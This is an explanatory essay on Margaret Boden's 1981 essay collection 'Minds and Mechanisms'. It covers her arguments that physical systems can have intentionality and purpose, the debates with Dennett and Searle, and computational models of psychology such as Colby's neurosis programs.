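# Margaret Boden's "Minds and Mechanisms" (1981): Essays on Mind, Purpose and Computer Models

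## The book, its author and the debate it entered

*Minds and Mechanisms: Philosophical Psychology and Computational Models* (1981) is a collection of thirteen essays on the philosophy of psychology by Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who spent most of her career at the University of Sussex. Boden argues that a purely physical system can have beliefs and purposes, and that psychologists can use ideas from computing to describe how. She also argues that a science of mind built on these ideas need not degrade the people it studies.

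Boden takes up four questions, which Gray (1983) copied from the dust jacket in a review for *Creative Computing* magazine. What is the mind, and what are particular mental phenomena such as intention, reasoning, choice and repression? What sorts of concepts does a theoretical psychology need? How can a mind be embodied? And how does psychology relate to physiology and biology? The question about embodiment is by far the oldest. A decision seems to have no weight or location, yet deciding to stand up moves a body of some seventy kilograms. Boden's answers rely throughout on what she calls the computational metaphor, which describes the mind in computing terms such as program, procedure and representation.

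### Contents and earlier printings

The Harvester Press in Brighton and Cornell University Press in Ithaca, New York, both published the book in 1981. The Harvester edition appeared in October at £20, according to the heading of *Machines with a Point of View*, a review by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Both editions run to 311 pages, and the last three pages of Cornell's contain a bibliography of Boden's own work. In Britain, *Minds and Mechanisms* was number 16 in the series Harvester Studies in Cognitive Science. Boden was the series' general editor, according to the front matter of an earlier volume by her colleague Sloman (1978).

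The book's thirteen essays fall into four parts. The first, "Explanation and Computation", includes "The Computational Metaphor in Psychology" and "The Case for a Cognitive Biology". The second, "What We Have in Mind", includes "The Structure of Intentions", "Real-World Reasoning" and "Implications of Language Studies for Human Nature". The third is "Psychologists Ancient and Modern". The fourth, "Values and Psychological Theory", includes "Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe" and "Optimism". Gray gives the titles of only these seven essays, none of which are from the third part.

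At least five of the seven essays predate the book. PhilArchive, an online index of philosophical writing, lists the first printings of four. The fifth began as a lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy, in the series that Vesey edited as *Human Values*.

| Year | Essay | Where it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | "Optimism" | *Philosophy*, vol. 41 |
| 1973 | "The Structure of Intentions" | *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*, vol. 3 |
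| 1976–77 | "Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe" | *Human Values*, Royal Institute of Philosophy Lectures, vol. 11 |
| 1979 | "The Computational Metaphor in Psychology" | *Philosophical Problems in Psychology* (Methuen) |
| 1980 | "The Case for a Cognitive Biology" | Aristotelian Society Supplementary Volume 54, in a symposium with Susan Khin Zaw |

The five papers are separate essays rather than chapters of a single treatise. The oldest is fourteen years older than the newest, and Boden wrote "Optimism" before she had published a book.

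*Intentionality and Physical Systems* (1970), an article in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, gives Boden's direct answer to how a physical thing can have a mind. It may or may not be in the collection, since Gray does not name it and six of the thirteen essays are unaccounted for. The same is true of two other papers that PhilArchive lists, "The Paradox of Explanation" (1962) and "Artificial Intelligence and Piagetian Theory" (1978). It is safest to read the 1970 article as an early statement of Boden's position and not to count it among the thirteen.

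### Margaret Boden

Boden went to Cambridge to read medical sciences, meaning to become a psychiatrist, and stayed on for philosophy. She was about to begin her clinical training in London when a telegram from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite led to a lectureship at Birmingham. She recalled in an interview with the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane (Macfarlane (2015), *Maggie Boden*) that the department was good but she grew bored, because she wanted to do the philosophy of psychology and of biology, and neither yet existed as a subject. She then spent two years at Harvard on a fellowship, studying social and cognitive psychology with Jerome Bruner. In 1965 she moved to Sussex, a new university that had promised to mix the disciplines, and in the early 1970s she was central to setting up its Cognitive Studies Programme, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025). The essays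 draw on two earlier books. *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972) analyses the concept of purpose, with much attention to William McDougall, an early twentieth-century psychologist who had put purpose at the centre of his theory of mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, which Harvester published in 1977, is a 537-page survey of the AI programs of the day and what they meant for the study of people.

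### The vocabulary

Most of the terms in these essays can be explained with one example. It comes from the Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor, who later debated Boden in *What Is Computational Psychology?* (Boden and Mellor, 1984). Someone sees a rainbow and infers that it is raining. Suppose she then picks up an umbrella.

Her belief is about the rain. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. Beliefs, fears, hopes and memories all have it, so the word does not refer specifically to intending to do things. A belief can also be about something that does not exist, as when a child believes that Father Christmas is on his way, and a person can look for, dread or long for such a thing. This makes intentionality awkward for a scientist, because a physical event such as a stone hitting a window requires the window to exist.

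A *purposive explanation* explains an action by the goal it served and by what the person believed and wanted. For example, a woman took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and believed that it was raining. This explanation can be correct even if her belief was false because the rain had stopped an hour earlier.

*Mechanism* is the view that living things and minds depend wholly on physical processes of cause and effect. When a person sees a handle and grasps it, for example, a mechanist holds that every step between the light reaching her eye and her hand closing depends on events in nerves, brain and muscle, and that no soul or vital force is involved.

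Mechanism is different from *reduction*, though the two are easily confused. Reduction concerns the statements of the sciences. To reduce psychology to physiology is to replace its statements with physiological ones, or translate them into physiological ones. Reducing "he is thirsty", for example, would mean replacing it, without loss, with a statement about the concentration of salt in the blood and the firing of certain brain cells. A mechanist can think that no such translation will ever succeed. Debts, similarly, exist only because of things that people physically did, said or wrote down, yet no description of the ink, the paper and the sound waves means the same as "he owes me ten pounds". In 1970 Boden held that the mind depends totally on physical processes, but that statements about it can't be translated into statements about those processes.

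A *representation* is an inner state that stands for something and can guide behaviour towards it. A man who remembers hanging his keys on the kitchen hook goes to the hook. He still goes there if his daughter has moved them, which is good reason to think that an inner record guides him rather than the keys themselves. Boden used the idea to define computation in the broadest sense as "the drawing of inferences from representations", in the words Mellor quotes. By that definition, the woman at the window was computing when she inferred the rain from the rainbow. Mellor accepted the definition and used it to ask how far a computational psychology could go.

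A *computational model* is a theory of a mental process written as a computer program, or in the terms programmers use to describe programs. For example, a psychologist may suspect that a child subtracts by starting from the right-hand column, borrowing when the upper digit is too small, and sometimes forgetting to adjust the next column. A program that follows these steps gives a definite answer to every sum, including wrong answers, and the psychologist can compare its answers with those in the child's exercise book.

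A typical AI program of the 1970s was a set of hand-written rules that operated on symbols standing for things in the world. One rule might be "if RAINING and GOING-OUT, then FETCH-UMBRELLA". People had typed in most of the program's knowledge.

### The quarrel over purpose

For several decades of the twentieth century, behaviourism was the leading approach in much of academic psychology, especially in the United States. Behaviourists explained behaviour by the past and present environment and avoided appeal to inner mental states. On their account, a rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, and there is no need to add that the rat wants or expects the food. They had respectable reasons for this restriction. Wants can't be observed, and purposes seem to be causes that work backwards, since the pellet that the rat has not yet reached can hardly be what moves its paw. Looking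 back in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Colin McGinn described a long period in which psychologists had treated "meaning" and "consciousness" as forbidden words (*Imagining an orgasm*). Purpose and subjectivity were treated in much the same way, and part of the case for Boden's book, in the jacket text that Gray copied, was that the computational metaphor makes them prominent again.

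People on the other side thought purpose far too important to drop, and concluded that it lies beyond any causal science. Humanistic psychologists such as Carl Rogers and Abraham Maslow focused on a person's own experience and choices, and many in that movement distrusted a science that treated people as mechanisms. Philosophers had a more exact version, which Boden described in 1970 as the common view of her profession and divided into two claims. The first is that nobody can reduce psychological language to physiological language. The second, much stronger claim is that where a psychological explanation of behaviour is appropriate, no underlying physical account can also adequately explain that behaviour.

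The further claim sounds odd on its own, but there is a real worry behind it. Suppose a physiologist could trace every step that led to the woman's arm movement, from retina to brain to biceps. Her wish to stay dry would then seem to play no part, because the arm would have moved anyway. Someone who is sure that she took the umbrella because she wanted to stay dry may therefore conclude that the physiologist's account must have a gap somewhere.

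Boden held that explaining behaviour by purposes is compatible with explaining it by physical causes, because both explanations describe the same system. For example, a person's wish to stay dry and the events in their nervous system can both explain what they do. Behaviourists and their opponents had tended to assume that the two kinds of explanation were incompatible, so behaviourists rejected purposes and their opponents gave up hope of a complete causal account. Boden agreed with the philosophers that the two descriptions are logically distinct and that neither can be translated into the other, but she also agreed with the mechanists that everything a person does depends on physical processes.

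Boden had already worked out much of this in *Purposive Explanation in Psychology*. Colby (1973), in a *Book Review* of that work, picked out her answer to the puzzle of backward causation. A goal that does not yet exist cannot direct behaviour, but the system's present model of the goal can, because a present model can be a cause like any other. Colby, a psychiatrist who built computer models of mental processes, was also convinced by Boden's argument that mechanistic explanations complement purposive ones and cannot replace them without a loss of explanatory power. He was hardly a neutral judge. He wanted every AI theorist to know the book, and his one formal criticism was that the publisher had put the notes at the back. He did doubt whether McDougall's theory, which Boden had proposed as a good one to simulate, was suitable, because it seemed to him too holistic to take apart.

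Boden owed the computational side of this to a book she picked up at Harvard, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. She told Macfarlane that it had changed her life. There were only about four interesting programs when it came out, yet the book applied the idea of a program to the whole of psychology, including motives and personality. Its basic unit was a loop of four steps: test, operate, test, exit. Someone hammering in a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it is not, checks again, and stops when it is. The goal is present from the start as the standard each test applies, so no future event has to cause the present action. By 2015 Boden thought the scheme "hugely simplistic", though she still called the book the manifesto of cognitive science. Her tutor at Cambridge, Margaret Masterman, had been one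 of the first people to work on machine translation, but Boden had seen no connection between that work and purpose or intention. She later explained that Masterman was asking what is in the mind, whereas anyone who writes a program has to say which processes happen and in what order.

Many others were taking the same approach. Psychologists came to speak of a "cognitive revolution", whose central claim, according to Casey and Moran in *The computational metaphor and cognitive psychology*, was that the mind is a computational system. Many of the early programs solved puzzles or proved theorems, but Boden had a somewhat different kind of case in mind. She had wanted to be a psychiatrist, and a condition she had read about before going to Cambridge stayed with her. This was hysterical paralysis, in which a patient cannot move an arm, although the same arm moves perfectly well under hypnosis.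 Nerve damage cannot explain this, and it does not fit the shape of the paralysis either. The affected part is the arm as a layman thinks of it, stopping at the shoulder, and no group of spinal nerves serves exactly that region. Boden told Macfarlane that the patient's idea of an arm structures the behaviour. A behaviourist has no place for such an idea, and a philosopher who holds that ideas play no causal role has to explain how this one can stop a muscle from contracting.

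## How a physical system can have beliefs and purposes

If a patient's idea of an arm can stop her muscles from contracting, then either ideas act on the body from outside physics or some physical systems have ideas. Boden defended the second view with a four-step argument in her 1970 article "Intentionality and Physical Systems".

1. Boden rejects the common view that a purely physical system cannot have intentionality, and with it the claim that a psychological explanation rules out an adequate causal one.
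2. A person is a psychological subject under one description and a purely physical system, of a certain sort, under another. Both descriptions are true of the same individual.
3. The two descriptions are logically distinct, and neither translates into the other.
4. The features of intentionality nevertheless depend totally on physical processes, and in that sense a purely causal account can explain them.

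Boden thinks of a want as belonging to the same system that the physiologist describes, so a complete physiology of arm movements would not rule out wants and beliefs. The history of science gives the opposing view some support, because demons were no longer needed to explain epileptic seizures once doctors traced the seizures to abnormal electrical activity in the brain. But a demon would be a separate agent, pushing on the body from outside. A pocket calculator is a closer comparison to Boden's view. We can explain why it shows 12 by saying that someone asked it for seven plus five, or by saying that current flowed through certain transistors, and the two explanations are compatible.

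"Reduction" can mean translation or dependence, and the calculator illustrates the difference. No list of voltages means the same as "seven plus five is twelve", and a machine made of brass cogs could do the same sum without any voltages. So the arithmetic can't be translated into electronics, but it does depend on the electronics, because the state of every transistor together settles the answer. Boden says that minds likewise depend on physical systems, though descriptions of minds can't be translated into physical descriptions. Mellor, who disagreed with her about much of computational psychology, also thought that facts about belief no more reduce to biology than biology does to physics.

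The claim that every thought depends on a brain state is rather weak by itself. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could accept it and still find it mysterious that brain states are about anything. Boden therefore needs to explain what sort of physical system has intentionality and how its physical workings produce it.

### Inner models

In 1874 Franz Brentano proposed that intentionality is what separates minds from everything else, because he could not see how a merely physical thing could be related to something that doesn't exist, such as a party that never takes place. The philosopher John Haugeland gives this explanation in a passage reproduced in *Robot Intentionality II*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi.

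Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher whom Boden cites along with Brentano, restated the matter as a point about sentences. "The prospector digs up gold" implies that there is some gold that he digs up, but "the prospector looks for gold" doesn't imply that there is any.

Sentences about beliefs are also peculiar because they can break the usual rule that if *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. Suppose Ann's neighbour writes thrillers under another name. If her neighbour is six feet tall, so is the thriller writer. But Ann may believe that her neighbour is dull without believing that the thriller writer is dull, because she doesn't know they are the same man. This is a good reason to doubt that talk of beliefs could ever be translated into talk of nerve cells, because a statement about a cell's weight or position stays true however one refers to the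 cell.

Boden also cites *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) by the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* mentions that Craik worked on servomechanisms for gun turrets during the war. A servomechanism measures the gap between where something is and where it should be, and moves to close it. Craik proposed that a creature carries a small-scale model of the world in its head and can try out actions on the model before taking them. The model need not look like what it represents. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine whose pulleys rise and fall in step with the sea.

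An inner model of this kind would produce both peculiarities. An architect's model of a hotel can stand on a table, and people can quarrel over it, even if nobody ever builds the hotel. Similarly, a model of a party can exist in a person's brain and cause them to go out and buy wine, whether or not the party takes place. Now suppose Ann's brain holds one record for the neighbour and another for the thriller writer, with no link between them. Adding to one record will then leave the other unchanged. Her behaviour depends on the records and the links between them, which are physical things that exist now.

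### A robot with a paralysed arm

The idea of an inner model is most important in explaining hysterical paralysis. In *A Polymath at Play* (2014), an interview with the *American Journal of Play*, Boden recalled that once she understood what a program was, she saw what was happening in these patients, and that she quite soon wrote a paper on how a robot could have the same condition. The 1970 article is probably that paper. Its references include Charcot, Janet and Bernheim, the French physicians who wrote the classic works on hysteria and suggestion.

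The hypnotic paralysis of the arm is puzzling because it ends at the line of a sleeveless shirt, which doesn't match the boundary of any set of nerves. Saying that hypnosis flips a switch controlling the arm doesn't explain why the switch should control exactly that much of the body.

Boden imagines a robot whose levers and wires copy human muscles and nerves. If an engineer programmed it not to make any movement powered by certain wires and levers, the result would resemble the paralysis that follows when a surgeon cuts or anaesthetises spinal nerves. Hysterical paralysis of the arm has a different boundary, the sleeve line. To reproduce it, the engineer has to give the robot some vision and a representation of "arm" that ends at that line, and then program it not to move its arm, defined that way.

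Every event in this robot is mechanical, and a patient technician could use the wiring to trace why each lever failed to move. But someone who knew only the wiring diagram, and not what the stored patterns stood for, would not know why the paralysis stopped at the shoulder. It stops there because that is where the robot's concept of an arm ends. If the engineer moved that boundary down to the elbow, the paralysis would move too, even with the levers and the wires that drive them unchanged. This supports Boden's claim that the psychological description contains information that the physical one leaves out, although nothing non-physical is going on.

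The robot is a thought experiment, so it is no evidence that real patients have a stored instruction of this kind. Boden said only that one could explain such things this way "in principle". But one coherent design is enough to answer her 1970 opponents, who said that no such system was possible.

### Goals that do not exist yet

Purpose raises Brentano's difficulty again, because the goal is in the future and doesn't exist yet. Boden again answers that the person has a model of it in the present. For example, a man walks to the shop because he now has a representation of himself with a loaf. In his review, Colby thought this solution became clear once one took computer models as the key analogy.

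The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw developed in the late 1950s, is a good example. Boden cites it in *Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe* (1977). The program stores descriptions of the current state and the goal. It compares them, picks a difference, and searches for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If the operation can't be applied yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it applicable and works on that in the same way.

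Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which he can reduce by driving. But his car won't start. It needs a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one, so telling them becomes a further subgoal, which he achieves by phoning.

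The program worked on puzzles and problems in logic. It might start with "R, and if not P then Q" and have to reach "Q or P, and R". It finds the parts in the wrong order and applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". It then finds an "if" where the goal has an "or", and applies a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping the two sides of the "or" then produces the goal.

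The standard for each comparison is there from the start, as it is when someone hammers in a nail. The program will even search for a goal that no series of operations can reach, much as people have searched for the fountain of youth.

The goal in memory is a pattern of electrical states, which is different from what it represents. Colby approved of how Boden dealt with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, whom Colby accused of confusing a symbolic code with the information coded. Two machines could store the same goal in different codes, and the same purpose would explain their behaviour.

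In *Multiple Personality and Computational Models*, a later paper, Boden described the General Problem Solver and most other goal-directed programs as essentially single-minded, because every subgoal serves one overall goal. In this important respect they are poor models of people, who have many motives competing for their attention and for the use of their hands. To show what a better model would need, she borrowed distinctions between urgency, insistence and importance from Sloman's work on motivation. Buying bread is urgent when the bakery is about to shut. A wish for one's favourite type of loaf can be insistent, meaning it keeps coming to mind, without being urgent. Eating something every day is important even when it is neither urgent nor insistent. A program that simply ranks its goals as strong or weak would miss these differences.

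### How to buy a loaf of bread

In "The Structure of Intentions" (1973), an essay in *Minds and Mechanisms*, Boden asks what a person has to have in mind to intend to buy a loaf of bread. The psychologist Fritz Heider had represented intentions as arrows, forces that push a person in a certain direction. Boden objected that an arrow has no parts, and that nobody can understand an intention without looking at its parts. The psychologist William Stephenson discusses the essay in detail in *Intentionality* (2006).

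Boden calls the intention to buy bread an action-plan. It represents the goal and contains sub-plans, at least partly ordered, for each stage of the errand, from getting to the shop and greeting the baker to paying for the loaf. It must allow for problems, such as the bakery being closed. The buyer also draws on general knowledge he had long before he wanted bread, including rules like borrowing from a friend when short of money or trying a plan that worked last time. Much of this knowledge is not conscious, and he could not put some of it into words, but Boden holds that it contributes to the structure of every intention.

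Beliefs therefore limit what a person can intend. Boden gives the example of a baby, who can hardly plan to spread arsenic on its father's toast because it doesn't know what poisons are called or what they do. However angry the baby is, its anger alone would not amount to that intention.

She also considers whether deeper motives could explain an intention more simply. She imagines six men queuing for bread. The first is hungry. The second wants to give his loaf to a beautiful, starving girl, for reasons other than charity. The third buys fifty loaves and eats them in an exhibition hall until he vomits. The fourth takes his to church for the harvest festival, and the fifth plans to sell his at a profit. The sixth cuts his loaf into cubes and lays them in a line to the royal palace, because the king has promised a princess to whoever does so. All six carry out much the same plan at the counter.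 Boden concludes that there is not even a reliable correlation between people's action-plans and their underlying drives. To explain why a man bought bread, an observer has to find out what he believed it would get him.

A plan made of sub-plans has to stop somewhere, or nobody would ever move. For Boden, it stops at basic actions such as raising an arm, which people do without a plan, as far as they can tell by introspection. Physiology explains what happens below that level. She refers to the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley, who thought that even simple skilled movements depend on a hierarchy of control in the nervous system. The essay thus explains part of what the 1970 article had only asserted, by showing roughly where a description in terms of goals ends and one in terms of nerves and muscles begins.

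Stephenson thought the essay masterly, but complained that concluding that intentions are complex is not the same as investigating their complexity. He was promoting his own research method, and the quantum theory he brought to the subject doesn't help, but his complaint is fair. Boden lists what a theory of intention must include, but her list falls short of a working model.

### Dennett's chess computer

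A year after Boden's article, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an account of belief that does not require an inner model. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could work from the machine's physical state, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could also work from the program, but the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in that way. Or the player could assume that the computer has certain information and the goal of winning, and ask what the most rational move would be. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance, and he calls anything whose behaviour we can predict this way an intentional system.

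Dennett thinks that doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs are misplaced. His definition requires only that people can explain and predict what it does by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. The predictions are the same whether one calls them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". People predict what animals will do in a similar way. Anyone who sees a mouse between a cat and some cheese knows which way it will go, without having studied its brain.

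This supports Boden on one point, since Dennett's player can switch from the intentional stance to the physical one without contradicting himself. But the two accounts differ on whether the machine's internal workings matter. A chess computer could have no representation of winning, only a table that pairs every possible position with a good reply. The intentional stance would predict its moves very well, so Dennett's definition counts it as an intentional system. On Boden's account of purpose, it is not trying to win, because nothing in it represents a win and guides its choice of move.

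Boden and Dennett also differ over hysterical paralysis. Dennett's intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. He says that when a person's behaviour stops making sense, we may give up the stance and treat him more like a mechanism with known patterns of response. Boden can keep using psychological terms for longer, because she can explain the paralysis by what a mistaken idea of an arm represents. But Dennett does not need to guess at inner structures that nobody has observed, which was a considerable advantage in 1971.

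Boden later found a use for both approaches. In her paper on multiple personality, she says that an interpretation of someone's behaviour can be challenged in two ways, "Does it make sense?" and "Is it actually true?" The intentional stance deals with the first question. A clinician may find that a patient's actions fit two life stories, one for each "personality". Whether a single human mind could really work like that is a question about how minds are organised, and Boden thought computational ideas could help answer it. This seems right, and it explains why successful prediction did not satisfy her.

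### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argues that running the right program is not enough for a mind. His main example is the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories, but he says the argument applies to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rule-book in English. People pass in slips of Chinese, which he can't read. The rules tell him which shapes to pass out in reply, and he follows them so well that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it too only matches shapes by rule.

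Unlike the philosophers Boden was arguing against in 1970, Searle agrees with her that a purely physical system can have intentionality. He thinks that brains are biological organs and that their physical processes cause it. But he denies that an inner model made of symbols would be enough, however well it guided behaviour. The architect's model shows why this is a serious objection. It is about a hotel because the architect means it to be, and one might suspect that the patterns in Boden's robot are about an arm only because an engineer intended them that way. Boden was herself cautious about machines, and Putnam reported that in *Minds and Mechanisms* she denies that computers could have intentional states except in a metaphorical sense.

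In *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, Boden (1988) replied to two claims she attributed to Searle. The first is that computational theories are purely formal and so cannot help us understand mental processes. The second is that computer hardware, unlike the protein in nerve cells, obviously lacks the causal powers to produce mental processes. Her summary that he thinks such theories "essentially worthless" is too strong, because Searle also recognised a "weak AI", on which simulating the mind is useful for studying it even though the simulation does not understand anything (*Chinese Room Argument*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

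Boden answered that Searle's argument about causal powers relied on intuition. It is not obvious how grey tissue could produce thoughts about restaurants, just as, before anyone knew the chemistry, it was not obvious how leaves could use light to feed a plant. Most of what biologists understand about nerve cells is how they pass on and process signals, and other materials might do that too, though Searle can reply that they might not. Neither of them knew which properties of the brain matter, but Searle claimed that silicon obviously lacks them.

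Searle had also considered a version in which the program controls a robot with cameras and limbs. He imagined himself inside the robot's head, shuffling symbols, and concluded that there was still no understanding of Chinese. Boden objected that this puts a whole person where the brain should be. It is the person who understands English, not their brain. Similarly, some cells in the visual system respond to edges without knowing what the person is looking at. So even if the man in the robot's head understands no Chinese, it does not follow that the robot understands none.

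Boden's best-known answer is the English reply, which holds that the man in Searle's Chinese room does understand something, namely the rule-book. He could forget 99 per cent of his English, but he needs words like "find" and "compare", and he has to understand "if". Boden argues that this small part of English is equivalent to the programming language that a computer understands when it runs the same program. She thinks of words as mini-programs, because a word in a language one knows sets off mental activity. An instruction in a running program also makes something happen, so she argues that programs are more than patterns of uninterpreted shapes. *Weak Strong AI*, a later defence of the English reply, concludes only that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding just by running a program.

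The reply is convincing about programs but less so about understanding. An instruction in a running program has effects, but so does a key in a lock, and the man can follow the rules only because he already knew English. Boden's comparison assumes that the computer's response to its instructions is a simple form of the man's understanding of his rules, which Searle would deny. She also says that learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and the world, such as between "cat" and the thing on the mat, and between words and the procedures that interpret them. The room has no causal connections between its Chinese symbols and the world. By Boden's standard, a computer that only exchanged slips of paper might understand its instructions, but it would not understand Chinese.

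## What computer models can do for psychology

A psychologist can use a program as a theory of how people understand, remember or deceive themselves without believing that the computer does any of these things. Such a theory could be right even if Searle is right. Boden defends this use of programs in "The Computational Metaphor in Psychology" (1979). She argues that programs give psychologists a vocabulary for inner processes, that writing a program forces them to make a theory explicit, and that running it exposes the theory's gaps.

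A woman who can't think of an actor's name may still know that it begins with B, reject every wrong name her husband suggests, and recognise the right one immediately. A behaviourist can record all this but has few words for her mental processes. In a programmer's terms, the name is in her memory, the search that should find it has failed, and a separate test for recognising it still works. The jacket text that Gray copied recommends computing concepts for describing psychological processes as well as for explaining them. This example is mostly description, since it identifies the part that failed without explaining why.

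The argument about explicitness was already old by 1979. In *Computer Models and Personality Theory*, Messick (1962) treated simulation partly as a kind of translation, and thought psychologists could learn from the rigour it takes to put a mental process into computer language. Suppose a theory says that people go to the restaurant they like best. A program with only that rule will send its imaginary diner to the same restaurant every night. Running the program makes it obvious that the theory left out something like boredom or curiosity.

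A program won't run until someone has settled every detail, including many that the theory leaves open. A psychologist can invent those details to get the program working, but that doesn't fill the gaps in the theory. Other people may also find it hard to tell which lines express the psychological theory and which are there only to make the program run.

### Same answers, different methods

Boden also set limits on what a program can show. The most important is that a program may do the same things as people by a different process. Putnam reported that she warned against the intellectual "imperialism" of some AI researchers and urged them to try to falsify strong claims, as Karl Popper recommended.

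In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits, such as 3, 8 and 5, and then say whether a particular digit, such as 8, was on it. One program for this task could compare 8 with each digit in turn. Another could keep a table with a slot for every digit and look only at slot 8. Both always give the right answer, but only the first takes longer when the list is longer. Sternberg found that each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to people's response times, which is evidence against the table. It doesn't prove that people compare the digits one by one, because a mind that compared them all at once, but more slowly when there were more of them, could produce the same delays.

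### Freud's defences as a program

Freud thought people protect themselves from painful thoughts by disguising them. A woman who can't bear to admit that she hates her father may come to think he hates her, or may pick quarrels with her boss instead. In her essay on Freud, Boden treats these defence mechanisms as operations on stored beliefs.

The clearest example is a program by Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who reviewed Boden's first book. His 1964 publications include "Programming a computer model of neurosis", written with John Gilbert, and "Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs", according to *Kenneth Colby*, a page from CASBS, the Stanford research centre where he was a fellow in 1961–62.

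Colby gave the program beliefs of the kind a patient expresses in therapy. Each was a short sentence with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "I hate father", and had a number for its emotional charge. Other beliefs concerned what the patient ought to feel. The program takes a belief and searches for others that conflict with it. A serious conflict raises a number that stands for anxiety, and if this number gets too high, the program rewrites the belief before expressing it. Here is what some of the rewriting rules would do to "I hate my father".

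| Defence | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Replace the object with someone similar | I hate my boss |
| Substitution | Replace the verb with a weaker one | I find fault with my father |
| Reversal | Replace the verb with its opposite | I love my father |
| Reflexion | Replace the object with oneself | I hate myself |
| Projection | Swap the subject and the object | My father hates me |

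The program expresses the new sentence, while the original belief stays in memory and can cause trouble again.

This design helps answer an old objection to Freud. Jean-Paul Sartre argued that a mental censor would have to know a thought to suppress it, so the person would both know and not know the same thing. In a program, one procedure can without contradiction read "I hate father" while the procedure that reports beliefs never receives it. As with Boden's paralysed robot, a coherent design shows that this kind of self-deception is possible, but it isn't evidence that patients have a censor.

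Treating defences as operations also lets a theorist combine them. Suppes and Warren (1975), in *On the Generation and Classification of Defence Mechanisms*, set out to define, generate and classify the defences systematically, and remarked that the psychoanalytic literature was full of comments on the need for this. If someone deflects "I hate my father" and then weakens the verb, the result is "I find fault with my boss", which a patient might believably say. Reflexion followed by reversal gives "I love myself". A theorist can check whether patients show every combination. If some never occur, the theory should explain why.

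Colby's program leaves out a great deal. It treats "hate" as a word with a strength, an opposite and some possible objects, and it has no record of what the father did or how his daughter felt about it. The programmer also has to list the people who can stand in for a father, whereas patients invent their own substitutes. Freud thought that Little Hans, a five-year-old boy, had substituted a horse for his father. Explaining that choice would take a lot of knowledge about fathers, horses and small boys.

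Colby then moved on to paranoia. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) described a model that could take part in an interview. A later version added a motive for projection. When something has gone wrong, the program first tests blaming itself, and if that would be too humiliating, it blames someone else. This is a better theory than a rule that only swaps subject and object, because it predicts when the swap will happen.

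Colby and colleagues proposed to judge their simulation by whether people could tell it from a paranoid patient. Passing that test would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because such patients are often evasive and suspicious, and an interviewer may mistake the program's failure to understand a question for a symptom. Boden's main limit would still apply even if the program imitated the conversation perfectly, since a quite different process might produce the same replies.

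### McDougall and Piaget

Boden also applied computational ideas to William McDougall and Jean Piaget. McDougall explained behaviour by purposes, which a program can represent as goals. His larger units, such as "sentiments", are harder to program. A sentiment organises many emotions around one object. A mother who loves her child is happy when he does well, afraid when he is in danger and angry with anyone who threatens him. A programmer could write a rule for each reaction, but the rules might miss what makes them all part of her love. This is one way to understand Colby's worry that McDougall's theory was too holistic to break into parts.

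The Swiss psychologist Piaget thought that children build up their understanding in stages. A five-year-old will typically say that pouring juice into a taller, thinner glass makes more juice, and a few years later she knows that it doesn't. Piaget explained such changes by "equilibration", in which a child's ways of thinking run into trouble and reorganise to deal with it. It is easy to write one program that makes the five-year-old's mistake and another that doesn't, but much harder to write a program that changes itself from the first into the second. "Equilibration" on its own does little more than name this process, which a theory of development has to describe to meet Boden's standard of explicitness.

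### Cognitive biology

In "The Case for a Cognitive Biology" (1980), Boden extended the vocabulary of knowledge and representation from psychology to biology. The proposal to do this came from Brian Goodwin, a biologist at Sussex, who held that the development of an organism's form is a cognitive process.

Goodwin (1978), in *A cognitive view of biological process*, first argues against reduction. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas by averaging over its molecules, but large biological molecules and nerve cells are so complex, and could interact in so many ways, that nobody could derive the shape of a leg from them. Goodwin therefore recommends looking for rules at the level of the leg. Newton similarly used the inverse square law to derive the orbits of the planets, even though nobody could derive that law from the mechanical properties of matter.

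Goodwin cites work by Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant, who published a rule of this kind in 1976 to explain how animals such as cockroaches and newts regrow their limbs. The rule treats the cells around a leg as if they were numbered like the hours on a clock. New cells always fill in missing numbers by the shorter way round, so if a graft puts a 3 next to a 6, a 4 and a 5 grow between them. The rule can explain, without reference to molecules, why extra limbs sometimes grow when an experimenter grafts a left leg onto a right stump.

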